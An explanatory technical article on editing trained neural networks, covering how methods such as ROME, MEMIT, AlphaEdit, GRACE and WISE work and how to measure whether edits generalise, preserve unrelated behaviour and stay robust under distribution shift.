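# Testing the robustness of edited models: which deep learning robustness methods carry over

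## What is an edited model, and what could make it fragile?

Model editing is a small, targeted change to a trained neural network, meant to alter one behaviour and leave the rest alone. The behaviour may be a single fact in a language model, such as the holder of a political office, or the way an image classifier treats one kind of scene. Practitioners edit models because retraining is expensive. According to *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022), training one language model, Meta's LLaMA, took 21 days on 2,048 graphics processors and cost more than 2.4 million dollars. Besides outdated facts, *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* (Zhu, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) lists private information that a model has memorised by accident and biases it has picked up from its training text as reasons to edit a model.

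*Edit at your own risk* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) describes an image classifier that recognises vehicles well on roads but noticeably worse on snow. The original task, which the model was trained and tested for, is to sort photographs from ImageNet, a large standard collection, into object classes. The editing task is to recognise vehicles on snow, and it is tested on a separate set of photographs from Flickr. The edit scope, the set of inputs for which the edit should change the output, contains only pictures of vehicles on snow.

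An edited model can be fragile in two ways. The new behaviour may appear only on inputs very close to those used to make the edit. Or the edit may hold while the rest of the model handles inputs such as blurred photographs or odd phrasings less well than before.

### One fact, three measures

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses the deliberately false fact that Michael Jordan now plays baseball. The original model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". Edit success is how often the edited model gives the new answer to the exact prompt used for the edit. Generalization is how often it also gives the new answer to other prompts in the edit scope, such as "What is Michael Jordan's sport?" Locality is how far outputs outside the scope stay unchanged, so a question about Kobe Bryant's sport should still produce "basketball".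 Terms vary between papers, and *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* (2024) lists efficacy and reliability as other names for edit success, and specificity and neighbourhood success as other names for locality.

Scoring rules also differ, so the same score can mean different things. Under the strict rule in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026), an edit about the president of Mexico counts as successful only if the model outputs "Claudia Sheinbaum". *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced CounterFact, a test set of 21,919 false facts, with a more lenient rule. An edit succeeds if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, so a model that ranks the two answers at random would score about 50%.

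Locality scores depend just as heavily on the choice of probes. Meng and colleagues found that randomly drawn unrelated questions measured damage poorly, because edits mostly affect neighbouring subjects. CounterFact therefore includes questions about subjects that share the old answer, such as Bryant for an edit to Jordan's sport, since both played basketball. The same three measures are still in use in 2026, including for models that take images as input. *ROSE* (2026) measures generalization on transformed images as well as rephrased questions.

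### How the main methods work

Most editors for language models work on the feed-forward blocks of a transformer, the network design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block processes each token's vector separately.

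**Constrained fine-tuning** is further training on the new facts with a limit on how far the weights can move. Zhu and colleagues minimise the average loss on the new facts subject to $\|\theta-\theta_0\|\le\delta$, where $\theta_0$ is the original weights and $\theta$ the edited ones. If $\delta$ is very small, the model does not learn the new facts, and if it is large, accuracy on the unmodified facts falls almost to zero. They would prefer to limit the rise in loss on all unmodified facts, but enforcing that takes a lot of computation, so they limit distance in weight space as an imperfect substitute. On GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Meng and colleagues measured 99.1% edit success for constrained fine-tuning but only 48.7% generalization. Without the constraint, generalization rose to 87.9% and locality fell from 70.3% to 40.4%.

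**Rewriting** treats one layer as a memory and calculates the new entry directly. In the snow example, the edit makes the layer respond to a snow-covered road as it responds to the original road. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), from Meng and colleagues, applies this idea to language models. To find where to edit, they ran a model on 1,000 factual statements, added noise to the subject's name, and then restored internal states one at a time to see which ones brought back the correct answer. Among the early steps of the computation, the feed-forward blocks in the middle layers mattered most, at the last token of the subject. ROME overwrites one association in one such block.

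MEMIT, ROME's successor, writes thousands of associations at once. It computes the best compromise between old and new associations, whereas ROME forces a single new one to hold exactly. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (six in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model). After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, Meng and colleagues measured 96.7% edit success for MEMIT and 21.0% for ROME applied one fact at a time.

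**AlphaEdit** (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds a restriction to this calculation. It uses 100,000 Wikipedia facts to estimate which input directions the layer uses for knowledge worth preserving, and lets the update act only on the remaining directions, called the null space. In theory, the layer's response to the preserved facts cannot change. After 2,000 edits to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, edit success on CounterFact was 98.9%, against about 66% for MEMIT. But locality fell from 89.5% before editing to 67.9%, so the protection evidently did not cover all of CounterFact's neighbouring subjects.

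Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the experiment and got very similar scores, then extended it. After 5,000 edits, edit success was 48 to 49% on all four models they tried, about what a coin toss would give under CounterFact's rule. GPT-J was back at 97.8% by 10,000 edits, but they could not say whether the recovery was real. On two newer small models, Gemma 2 and Phi-3, edit success was below 50% after 2,000 edits.

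**Learned editors** use a small auxiliary network to calculate weight updates. MEND, introduced by Mitchell, Lin and colleagues in *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021), starts from the gradient, the direction in which ordinary fine-tuning would push the weights for one example, and transforms it into an update with fewer side effects. The auxiliary network is trained on practice edits, with one penalty for wrong answers to rephrased questions and another for changed answers to unrelated ones. This training makes the network dependent on the edited model's starting weights, and *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023) warns that MEND deteriorates as edits accumulate and the weights move away from that starting point.

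Methods with **added memories** leave the original weights unchanged. GRACE keeps a codebook beside one layer. Each entry holds a key (the input that reached the layer for a corrected example), a replacement output and a radius. If a new input falls within a key's radius, the model uses the replacement; otherwise the original layer runs. Hartvigsen and colleagues note that a larger starting radius makes edits more general but also interferes more with unrelated inputs. *WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) copies one feed-forward matrix and writes the edits into the copy. A router sends a query to the copy if the copy's output differs enough from the original's.

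Wang and colleagues compared several of these editors on LLaMA-2-7B using zsRE, a set of factual questions. Each cell gives edit success, generalization and locality, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Editor | After 1 edit | After 1,000 sequential edits |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.85 / 0.80 / 0.99 | 0.01 / 0.01 / 0.00 |
| MEMIT | 0.84 / 0.81 / 0.99 | 0.04 / 0.04 / 0.02 |
| MEND | 0.95 / 0.93 / 0.98 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 |
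| GRACE | 0.99 / 0.36 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 0.08 / 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.98 / 0.92 / 1.00 | 0.77 / 0.72 / 1.00 |

These figures come from the WISE developers themselves and seem to conflict with Hartvigsen and colleagues' claim that GRACE edits generalize to new inputs, though those experiments used other, mostly older models. Methods that rewrite the original weights clearly handle sequential editing (many edits to the same model, one after another) much worse than other methods do. Newer editors have improved on this but still face the trade-off. In *KLOD* (2026), which tests 3,000 sequential edits, two strong fine-tuning methods kept high edit success and generalization while their locality on CounterFact collapsed. KLOD itself has the best locality but weaker generalization.

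### The rank-one update, step by step

ROME's calculation shows fairly directly how an edited fact can fail. Meng and colleagues regard the second of the two weight matrices in a feed-forward block, $W$, as a store of key-value pairs. The key $k$ is an input vector that represents the subject, and the value $v = Wk$ is an output vector that carries what the model associates with that subject.

ROME first computes a key, $k_*$. It runs the subject's name through the model after each of about 50 short random snippets of text, reads the vector that enters $W$ at the last token of the name, and averages these vectors. It then uses gradient descent to find a value, $v_*$, a vector that makes the model answer "baseball" when substituted for the block's output. A penalty term keeps the predictions for "Michael Jordan is a" close to what they were.

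What remains is to find a matrix $\hat W$ that satisfies $\hat W k_* = v_*$ exactly and disturbs the pairs already in the store as little as possible. This problem has a closed solution:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*},\qquad C = KK^{\top}$$

The columns of $K$ are the stored keys. Nobody can list them all, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text. The factor $v_* - Wk_*$ is the gap between the value they want and the value the layer gives now. The added matrix is a single column times a single row, which is what "rank one" means, and so everything it contributes to the output is a multiple of that gap. For any other key $k$ the edited layer returns

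$$\hat W k = Wk + s(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*),\qquad s(k)=\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

$s(k)$ is the share of the edit that the key $k$ receives, and it equals 1 for $k_*$ itself. A key gets a large share if it points the same way as $k_*$ after the correction by $C^{-1}$, and a small share if it does not, regardless of meaning.

Take a toy layer with two-number keys. The two numbers of each value are a score for basketball and a score for baseball, and the model answers with the higher one. Before the edit the layer adds up the key and puts the sum on basketball. Jordan's key is $k_*=(1,0)$, the old value is $(1,0)$, and the new one should be $v_*=(0,1)$, so the gap is $(-1,1)$. If the stored keys are spread evenly, $C$ is the identity matrix and drops out:

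$$\hat W=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The edited layer maps $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$, so the model answers that Jordan plays baseball. Suppose a rewording of Jordan's name produces the key $(0.3,\,0.9)$. Its share is 0.3 and the output is $(0.9,\,0.3)$, so the answer is still basketball, even though the input is within the edit scope. Suppose Bryant's key is $(0.8,\,0.6)$. Its share is 0.8 and the output is $(0.6,\,0.8)$, so the model's answer for Bryant also changes to baseball.

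The matrix $C$ is meant to prevent accidents like Bryant's. If the store holds one key along each axis plus nine copies of Bryant's key, the formula turns the update away from that key's direction, and his share falls to 0.19. AlphaEdit's restriction is stricter. If Bryant's key is protected, his share is exactly zero, ignoring the other terms in AlphaEdit's objective.

| Input | Key | Before | Edit, even store | Edit, Bryant's key common | Edit, Bryant's key protected |
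|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Jordan, reworded | (0.3, 0.9) | (1.2, 0) | (0.9, 0.3) | (1.82, −0.62) | (2.1, −0.9) |
| Bryant | (0.8, 0.6) | (1.4, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (1.21, 0.19) | (1.4, 0) |

In this geometry, protecting Bryant pushes the reworded Jordan even further from baseball. Protecting a second key in a new direction would make any edit impossible. Real layers have thousands of directions, so protected keys restrict edits far less, but Suresh and Hariharan suspect that a similar restriction causes the drop at 5,000 edits.

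### Keys that do not follow meaning

The toy keys were invented, but Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured real ones in LLaMA-2 in *Keys to Robust Edits*. They used the same $C^{-1}$-corrected similarity, scaled so that the original key scores 1. Rewording the subject ("Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia") or shuffling its tokens generally brought the similarity below 0.4, sometimes to the level of a random key. Adding 512 tokens of unrelated text lowered it less, to between 0.2 and 0.9. ROME's success rate also fell, from 100% on the original prompt to 89.8% with the added text, 61.0% with a reworded subject and 13.0% with shuffled tokens. Users are unlikely to type a scrambled name, so the shuffling test mainly shows how much the key depends on word order.

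Yan and colleagues also searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for unrelated passages with keys close to those of CounterFact subjects. The closest match for Michael Jordan was a passage about career assists that breaks off at the name "Kobe". For the BMW Z3, it was a rally report ending in "The Toyota Celica". They conclude that an edit to the subject must affect the matching passage, and vice versa. This is right at the edited layer, but a shifted vector does not always change the model's answer, and in their own tests ROME left 96.1% of related facts intact.

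Their analysis requires every key for the same fact to have a similarity to $k_*$ above one threshold, and every unrelated key to have a similarity below another. In their formulas, both thresholds fall as $v_*$ gets longer, so a stronger edit reaches more paraphrases but also more unrelated prompts. Choosing the radius in GRACE involves the same tradeoff in a simpler form.

Another mismatch arises because ROME takes the key from the last token of the subject's name. In a GPT-style model, the vector at a token depends only on the text up to that token. "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and "Michael Jordan was born in" therefore have the same key at the end of the name, and both receive the full edit. Only later steps in the network can separate them. Adding "not" after the name doesn't change the key either. This may partly explain why, in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025), it seemed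 to make little difference whether the edited sentence or the test sentence contained "is" or "is not".

AlphaEdit's null-space restriction does not remove the problem of shared wording. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) checked two sets of prompts unrelated to the edited fact. The most likely next token changed for 56.6% of the prompts that resembled the edit in wording and for 49.3% of those that did not. The gap is modest, and the second figure is perhaps more worrying, since the edit should not have affected those prompts.

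### Four kinds of robustness test

Long before anyone edited models, researchers had built tests for how networks behave under conditions that ordinary test sets leave out. A distribution-shift test keeps the weights and correct answers fixed and changes the inputs systematically, for instance by blurring every photograph. Brown and colleagues apply such tests to edited models and report separate penalties for the original task and the editing task. An adversarial test also keeps the weights fixed, but it searches a permitted range of inputs, such as tiny changes to the pixels or rewordings that keep the meaning, for one on which the model fails. It therefore measures the worst case, while a shift test measures the average. A weight-perturbation test keeps the inputs fixed and changes the weights by adding random noise, storing them at lower precision, training the model further, or mixing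 original and edited weights in a chosen proportion, which is called weight interpolation. Formal verification usually fixes the weights and tries to prove that the answer stays the same for every input in a region. A proof covers inputs that nobody has tried, but someone must first define the region mathematically, which is easy for the brightness of pixels and much harder for all the ways of asking which sport Michael Jordan plays.

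## How is the robustness of the edit separated from that of the whole model?

To separate the robustness of the edit from that of the whole model, Brown and colleagues keep one test set for the original task and another for the editing task, and make a shifted copy of each. Blur is an example of such a shift. If a classifier edited to recognise vehicles on snow makes a new mistake on a blurred photograph of a dog, which belongs to the original task, that means the edit has damaged the rest of the model. A mistake on a blurred photograph of a truck on snow, which belongs to the editing task, suggests that the edit does not hold under blur.

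Let $f$ be the model before the edit and $f'$ the model after it, and let a tilde mark the shifted copy of a test set $D$. The original-task penalty is

$$P_{\text{orig}}=\mathrm{Acc}(f',\tilde D_{\text{orig}})-\mathrm{Acc}(f,\tilde D_{\text{orig}})$$

and the editing-task penalty is

$$P_{\text{edit}}=\mathrm{Acc}(f',\tilde D_{\text{edit}})-\mathrm{Acc}(f',D_{\text{edit}}).$$

A negative value means a loss, and Brown and colleagues mostly found losses. Although the two formulas look alike, $P_{\text{orig}}$ compares two models on the same shifted images, while $P_{\text{edit}}$ compares the edited model's results on clean and shifted images.

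### What the penalties leave out

The accuracies in this table are made up to show how the penalties behave. Edits A and B are alternatives with different side effects on the original task.

| Test images | Unedited, clean | Unedited, blurred | Edited, clean | Edited, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing task (vehicles on snow) | 50% | 40% | 80% | 62% |
| Original task, edit A | 76% | 50% | 71% | 46% |
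| Original task, edit B | 76% | 50% | 76% | 46% |

The editing-task penalty of 62 − 80 = −18 points overstates how fragile the edit is, because the unedited model also lost 10 points to blur. Only 8 of the 18 points are new. On blurred pictures of vehicles on snow, the edited model is right 62% of the time and the unedited one 40%, so the edit still gains 22 points. Used alone, the penalty can also rank edits in the wrong order. An edit that changed nothing would score −10, better than this useful one, and an edit that made the model fail on every picture of a vehicle on snow would score 0.

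The original-task penalty has a similar gap, because it does not subtract any loss of clean accuracy. Edits A and B both get −4. Edit A lowers the model's accuracy on clean pictures by 5 points, and blur then lowers it by a further 25 points, compared with 26 before the edit. The model has become slightly worse in general, but no more sensitive to blur. Edit B leaves clean accuracy unchanged, but blur now lowers accuracy by 30 points, so the model has become less robust.

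Both measures need the two accuracies that their formulas omit. For the editing task, one has to run the unedited model on the clean and the shifted pictures and subtract its drop. For the original task, one has to run both models on the clean pictures and subtract the change. The result is the same expression in both cases:

$$E=\big[\mathrm{Acc}(f',\tilde D)-\mathrm{Acc}(f',D)\big]-\big[\mathrm{Acc}(f,\tilde D)-\mathrm{Acc}(f,D)\big]$$

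In the example, $E$ is −8 for the editing task, +1 for edit A and −4 for edit B. An edit that does nothing has $E=0$, so results for the editing task should include both $E$ and the gain on shifted data (22 points here).

Researchers met the same problem before anyone applied shift tests to edited models. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) define "relative robustness" in the same way as $P_{\text{orig}}$, but for any robustness intervention instead of an edit. They warn that clean accuracy is a confounder. In their example, one model falls from 80% to 75% under shift and another from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted data, but it loses 14 points and the first loses only 5. They therefore pair relative robustness with effective robustness, which is the accuracy under shift beyond what a model's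 clean accuracy would predict. They base that prediction on a curve fitted to 78 standard ImageNet models. $E$ is cruder because it assumes that each extra point of clean accuracy always adds a point under shift, but fitting a curve for vehicles on snow would require testing many models on that task first.

One can also divide the two drops in accuracy instead of subtracting them. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) divides a network's rise in error under corruption by the rise for AlexNet, an older network. With the unedited model as the reference, the edited model's drop on the editing task is 18/10, or 1.8 times as large. Yet the two models kept nearly the same share of their clean accuracy under blur, 80% for the unedited model and 77.5% for the edited one. The unedited model was right on only half of the clean pictures, so it had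 less accuracy to lose. I don't think any one of these numbers is enough on its own, so it seems best to publish all four accuracies for each task.

### What changes with language models

Brown and colleagues did not test language models. For the language model edit that makes Michael Jordan a baseball player, the editing test set would contain questions about his sport, and the original test set would contain questions and tasks unrelated to the edit. Shifted copies could add typing errors or a long stretch of unrelated text.

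Editing a model to recognise trucks on snow only moves it towards labels that were already correct, whereas editing a fact changes which answers count as correct. Someone has to decide which questions that change affects. If a tester misjudges whether a question is affected, the test may count a successful change as damage, or damage as success.

The comparison with the unedited model also needs adjusting. Before the edit, the model almost never answers "baseball", so it scores about zero with or without typing errors, and there is no drop to subtract. A reasonable substitute is to score the unedited model on the old answer. If typing errors lower its score on "basketball" by 10 points, a 10-point drop on "baseball" after the edit is normal for this model.

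The shift must not change the correct answer. Blurring an image of a truck does not change its correct label, but adding a few words to a prompt, such as "before he changed sports", can make "basketball" the right answer again.

### Defining the edit scope

Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, define the edit scope as all inputs "whose true label is affected by the edit". If the edit makes Boris Johnson the UK prime minister, the scope includes rewordings of the question of who holds that office, but also "Boris Johnson is the PM of where?" and "True or False: Theresa May is the UK PM". They call an input hard in-scope if it takes some reasoning to get from the edit to the answer, and hard out-of-scope if it resembles the edit but is outside its scope. For example, after an edit to the class of the destroyer USS Lawrence, a question about the class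 of USS Sumner should get the same answer as before. They acknowledge that the correct scope "may be unknown or ambiguous", so they specify it with a dataset of examples.

Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues (2025), in *SAKE*, treat the scope as a distribution of inputs instead of a single prompt. In slightly simplified notation, their objective is

$$\min_{f'}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)}\,\mathcal L\big(f'(x),y^*\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f'(x)=f(x)\ \text{ for all }x\notin\mathcal X_e,$$

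where $\mathcal X_e$ is the edit scope, $x$ is drawn from it, $y^*$ is the right answer to $x$ after the edit, and $\mathcal L$ measures the error. $y^*$ need not be the new answer in the edit itself. If the edit changes the US president, the right answer to a question about the president's son is another name again.

The minimised term concerns whether the edit holds, and the constraint concerns the rest of the model. The constraint covers every input outside the scope, including shifted ones, so a model that satisfied it exactly would have an original-task penalty of zero. Nobody can check every input, so Scialanga and colleagues approximate the scope with sample sentences written by a language model such as GPT-4 or by a human expert. They used 100 paraphrases per edit, and added 10 or about 50 implications when testing logical implications. Their method, SAKE, leaves the weights unchanged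 and changes the model's internal activations whenever a new prompt is close enough to the centre of the samples. Choosing the permitted distance involves the same trade-off as choosing the radius in GRACE. Scialanga and colleagues say it is unclear whether the samples match the true scope, and SAKE does not cover reverse relations.

If the scope is treated as a distribution, the score also depends on how often each kind of question occurs. Suppose an edited model answers 95% of paraphrases and 25% of implications correctly. Its accuracy is 88% on a test with nine paraphrases for every implication, but 60% on a test with equal numbers of each. A tester who changed the mix along with the wording could therefore see a large editing-task penalty even if the new wording did no harm. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this by scoring paraphrases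 (generalization) and downstream implications (portability) separately.

### Ripple effects

Paraphrases clearly belong to the scope, because they are questions about the edited fact itself. It is harder to decide whether facts that follow from it belong too. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) defines the ripple effect of an edit as all the further facts that the model would have to add, change or delete to match the world after the edit. The paper's benchmark, RippleEdits, has six kinds of test, illustrated with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

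| Test | Example | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Carminowe's sibling? | should change |
| Compositionality I | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | should change |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | should change |
| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | should change |
| Preservation | Is Tyka Nelson still a sibling? | should stay |
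| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | should stay |

The first four tests belong with the editing task, and the last two test damage to nearby facts. Cohen and colleagues wrote the benchmark's logical rules by hand for 54 relations and stayed within two steps of the edited fact. They count only edits that succeeded and queries whose original answers the unedited model knew. This provides part of the missing comparison, but it also removes a lot of data. When the edited facts were chosen at random, only about a third of the queries remained for GPT-J.

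ROME scored 53.8% on logical generalization for those random facts in GPT-J, but only 5.5% for facts about popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues suspect that popular subjects have more connected facts to update. Scores on aliases were much higher, at least 86.8% in every setting. Cohen and colleagues also left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". On LLaMA this beat ROME by 29 points on average. So the model could often work out the consequences of a new fact when it read the fact in the prompt, and much of the failure seems to come from the way ROME stores the fact.

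In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) test an edit's consequences with questions that chain two to four facts, such as "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" after an edit to the prime minister. They argue that an edit is truly successful only if these answers change too. After ROME edits, GPT-J recalled 88.3% of the edited facts, and for 84.6% of the questions it could recall every fact in the chain separately. But it answered only 7.4% of the chained questions correctly, even though a correct answer to any one of three phrasings counted.

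Only about 33 points of the gap between the edited model's 7.4% and 100% appeared after the edit. The unedited model answered only 40.5% of the questions with their old answers, although Zhong and colleagues had kept only chains whose facts it knew. When they prompted the models to reason step by step, the difference between the unedited and edited models narrowed to about 20 points (39.5% against 19.9%). The comparison isn't perfect, since the new answers come from invented facts and may be harder to reach. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) scores the edited fact, the unedited fact and the two-step question separately, which shows whether a wrong answer comes from a missing fact or from a failure to combine two facts.

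Some papers use the term "ripple effects" differently. In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026), it means unintended changes to other facts. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for both intended and unintended changes, and measures each with its own rate. The positive rate is the share of the facts that should change that actually do. The negative rate is the share of the nearby facts that should stay the same that go from right to wrong, so facts the unedited model already had wrong don't count as damage. On GPT-J, five editors averaged a positive rate of 62.5% and a negative rate of 64.7%.

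Scores also depend on which facts the editor is given. In *SUIT* (2025), AlphaEdit reaches 21% on logical generalization after single edits to popular subjects. Huang and colleagues report about 60% for AlphaEdit on each of three models, but they give every editor the related facts as additional edits. On aliases, AlphaEdit scores higher in *SUIT* (100%) than in Huang and colleagues' tests (about 62%). The models and the number of edits may also differ, so I would not compare RippleEdits scores across papers without checking the set-up.

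### Do consequences belong to the scope?

Cohen and colleagues admit that it is unclear how to determine automatically which facts an edit should affect. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue that the difficulty is more fundamental than missing data. Model editing is a form of belief revision, and philosophers have no agreed general account of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new.

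One example in the literature is an edit stating that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country, so a test of Obama's nationality after the edit has no clear right answer. What follows from an edit also depends on background beliefs, so two rational agents can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Most edits also come without context. An edit that makes Michael Jordan a baseball player leaves his basketball titles intact if he switched sports, but not if he never played basketball. *EVEDIT* (2024) tries to supply the missing context by attaching an event description to each edit, which helps determine what else remains true. GPT writes these descriptions, so the scope of the edit depends on what it generates.

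Many consequences of an edit are also only probable. Suppose 70% of graduates from school A become architects, compared with 20% from school B, and a model assigns a 95% probability to a woman having gone to A and 5% to B. The probability that she is an architect is then 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 67.5%. After an edit that swaps the probabilities of the two schools, it should be 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 22.5%. The edit affects her probable occupation, but no new fact about it follows with certainty, so a benchmark that marks each fact as "changes" or "stays" can't represent this effect.

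Hase and colleagues built a test where the right probabilities are known. They generated a corpus of 204 million tokens about a hypothetical world in which, for example, a person's education influences their occupation. They trained a small language model (83 million parameters) on this corpus and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. They edited the language model with a rank-one form of fine-tuning. The Bayesian model treats each edit as new evidence with a stated weight and calculates the probabilities the language model should assign after the edit.

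The edited model always gave the new answer to the edited prompt. But when the edit should also have changed the answer to a connected fact about the same subject, accuracy on that fact fell from 97% to 1% after the edit. Answers about other subjects hardly changed. The model's probabilities for statements and their negations were also inconsistent, but the error was 0.22 before the edit and 0.23 after it, so the edit caused almost none of the inconsistency. Hase and colleagues note that a larger model might do better, and that they chose the dependencies in their world. The 1% is therefore good evidence that a local edit can fail to spread to its probable consequences, but weak evidence of how often this happens in large models.

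Whether this counts as a failure of the edit depends partly on how one views a language model. If it has beliefs and aims at truth, it should revise them coherently. If it is more like a database, Hase and colleagues point out, the people who maintain it are responsible for keeping the entries consistent, so a tester could reasonably limit the scope to the edited fact in all its wordings. Either way, users will ask about the consequences of the edited fact and get wrong answers.

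For robustness tests, I would put paraphrases and aliases in the editing test set. I would score strict logical consequences separately and report that score alongside the unedited model's score on the old answers. Scoring probable consequences requires a target probability, which is rarely available outside an artificial world. I would leave questions like Obama's nationality after the compatriot edit out of both test sets, because neither a changed nor an unchanged answer would be an error.

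## Do shifted-image benchmarks work on edited vision models?

Both penalties require shifted test images, and researchers had collected many of these for the original task before anyone edited a classifier. The shifted sets start from the ImageNet validation set, which has 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes. Brown and colleagues and *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) explain that each shifted version changes something different about it.

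| Test set | Images | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | The validation photographs with blur, artificial weather and other corruptions | Image quality |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes | Style and texture |
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that a fixed group of ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong | Unusual viewpoints, backgrounds and appearances |
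| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches of ImageNet classes | Photograph to line drawing |
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, collected in much the same way as the originals | Sampling |

ImageNet-C comes with code that corrupts any photograph, so a tester can blur photographs of vehicles on snow as well as ImageNet's own images, and measure both penalties. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A are fixed collections of images. A tester can use them as they are to measure the original-task penalty, but would first need to find drawings of vehicles on snow to test the snow edit on drawings.

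A model similar to the ResNet-50 classifiers used to select ImageNet-A's images has close to zero accuracy on them before editing, so an edit can hardly lower that accuracy. A small original-task penalty on ImageNet-A may therefore just reflect the low starting accuracy.

Unedited models also perform poorly on shifted images. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of everyday change, such as JPEG compression and altered brightness, and found that they were generally not robust.

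### Vehicles on snow

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) introduced the snow edit in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*. They took one ImageNet photograph of a police van, marked the road by hand and covered it with snow texture. They then used both versions to rewrite the last convolutional layer of VGG16, an older image classifier. The edit uses no class labels.

The test photographs show seven other classes: racing cars, army tanks, fire engines, car wheels, traffic lights, school buses and motor scooters. If the model does better on these, it has learned something about snow and not only about police vans. Rewriting reduced errors in several classes, while fine-tuning on the same picture did not help.

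The test set has only about 130 photographs. Santurkar and colleagues found about 20 usable ones per class, and only nine of traffic lights. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is about 4 percentage points for the whole set and 11 for a class of 20. The set is therefore large enough to detect a large improvement, but not to rank editors with similar accuracy.

An edit that teaches a model to ignore snow might reduce accuracy on classes that depend on snow, such as "ski". Santurkar and colleagues therefore tested the edited model on the 246 ImageNet test images that contain snow, which is a good test of locality because damage is most likely there. Accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a net loss of three images.

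Kim and Do (2025), in *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing*, reused the snow photographs on three versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. They used a few pictures of an object with and without snow to compute a direction that represents snow inside the model, then trained a small part of the network to remove it. Average accuracy rose from 53–60% to 73–78%. A baseline that follows the 2021 approach reached 72–75%. With about 140 photographs, the difference of one to four points between the two methods could easily be chance.

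Santurkar and colleagues also edited CLIP to resist typographic attacks, such as a handwritten note reading "iPod" that makes CLIP classify a teapot or a mug as an iPod. The edit made the model treat the word as a blank patch, and using a single example picture, it corrected every error on their photographs of six household objects. Fine-tuning several layers also corrected many errors, but it lowered accuracy on real iPods and made the model classify other objects as teapots, the class in the training picture.

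*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) tested this kind of edit under a real shift. The edit switches off 300 components of a CLIP model, 0.4% of the total, chosen using images with digitally pasted text. Accuracy rose from 51% to 89% on new images with pasted text, and from 54% to 86% on photographs with real written notes. The editing-task penalty for moving from pasted to real text is −3 points. The unedited model did 3 points better on the real notes, so subtracting its change from the edited model's gives $E=-6$. The edit still raises accuracy by 32 points on the shifted images, which is probably what a user cares about most.

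For a larger test, Santurkar and colleagues built an automatic pipeline. One network finds a concept in ImageNet photographs, such as wheels, and another gives it a new texture, such as wood. The test gives each editing method a few restyled pictures from one class, then measures how well the edited model handles the same change in other classes. With three examples, rewriting often reduced errors in the other classes by more than 20 percentage points, even when the test used a different wooden texture. Fine-tuning corrected errors in the class used for the edit but usually caused more errors than it fixed in the others. The comparison covers only settings that reduce ordinary accuracy by at most 0.25%, so it favours methods that work well within that limit.

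### Corrupting the images after an edit

Using a different wooden texture already tests the edit under a mild shift. Brown and colleagues used the same pipeline for a much broader test on VGG16 and a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They combined 17 concepts, such as mountains, roads and sea, with eight styles, such as graffiti and autumn trees, to make 136 editing sets. They then applied 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity to each validation set, producing 95 corrupted copies per set and 12,920 in all.

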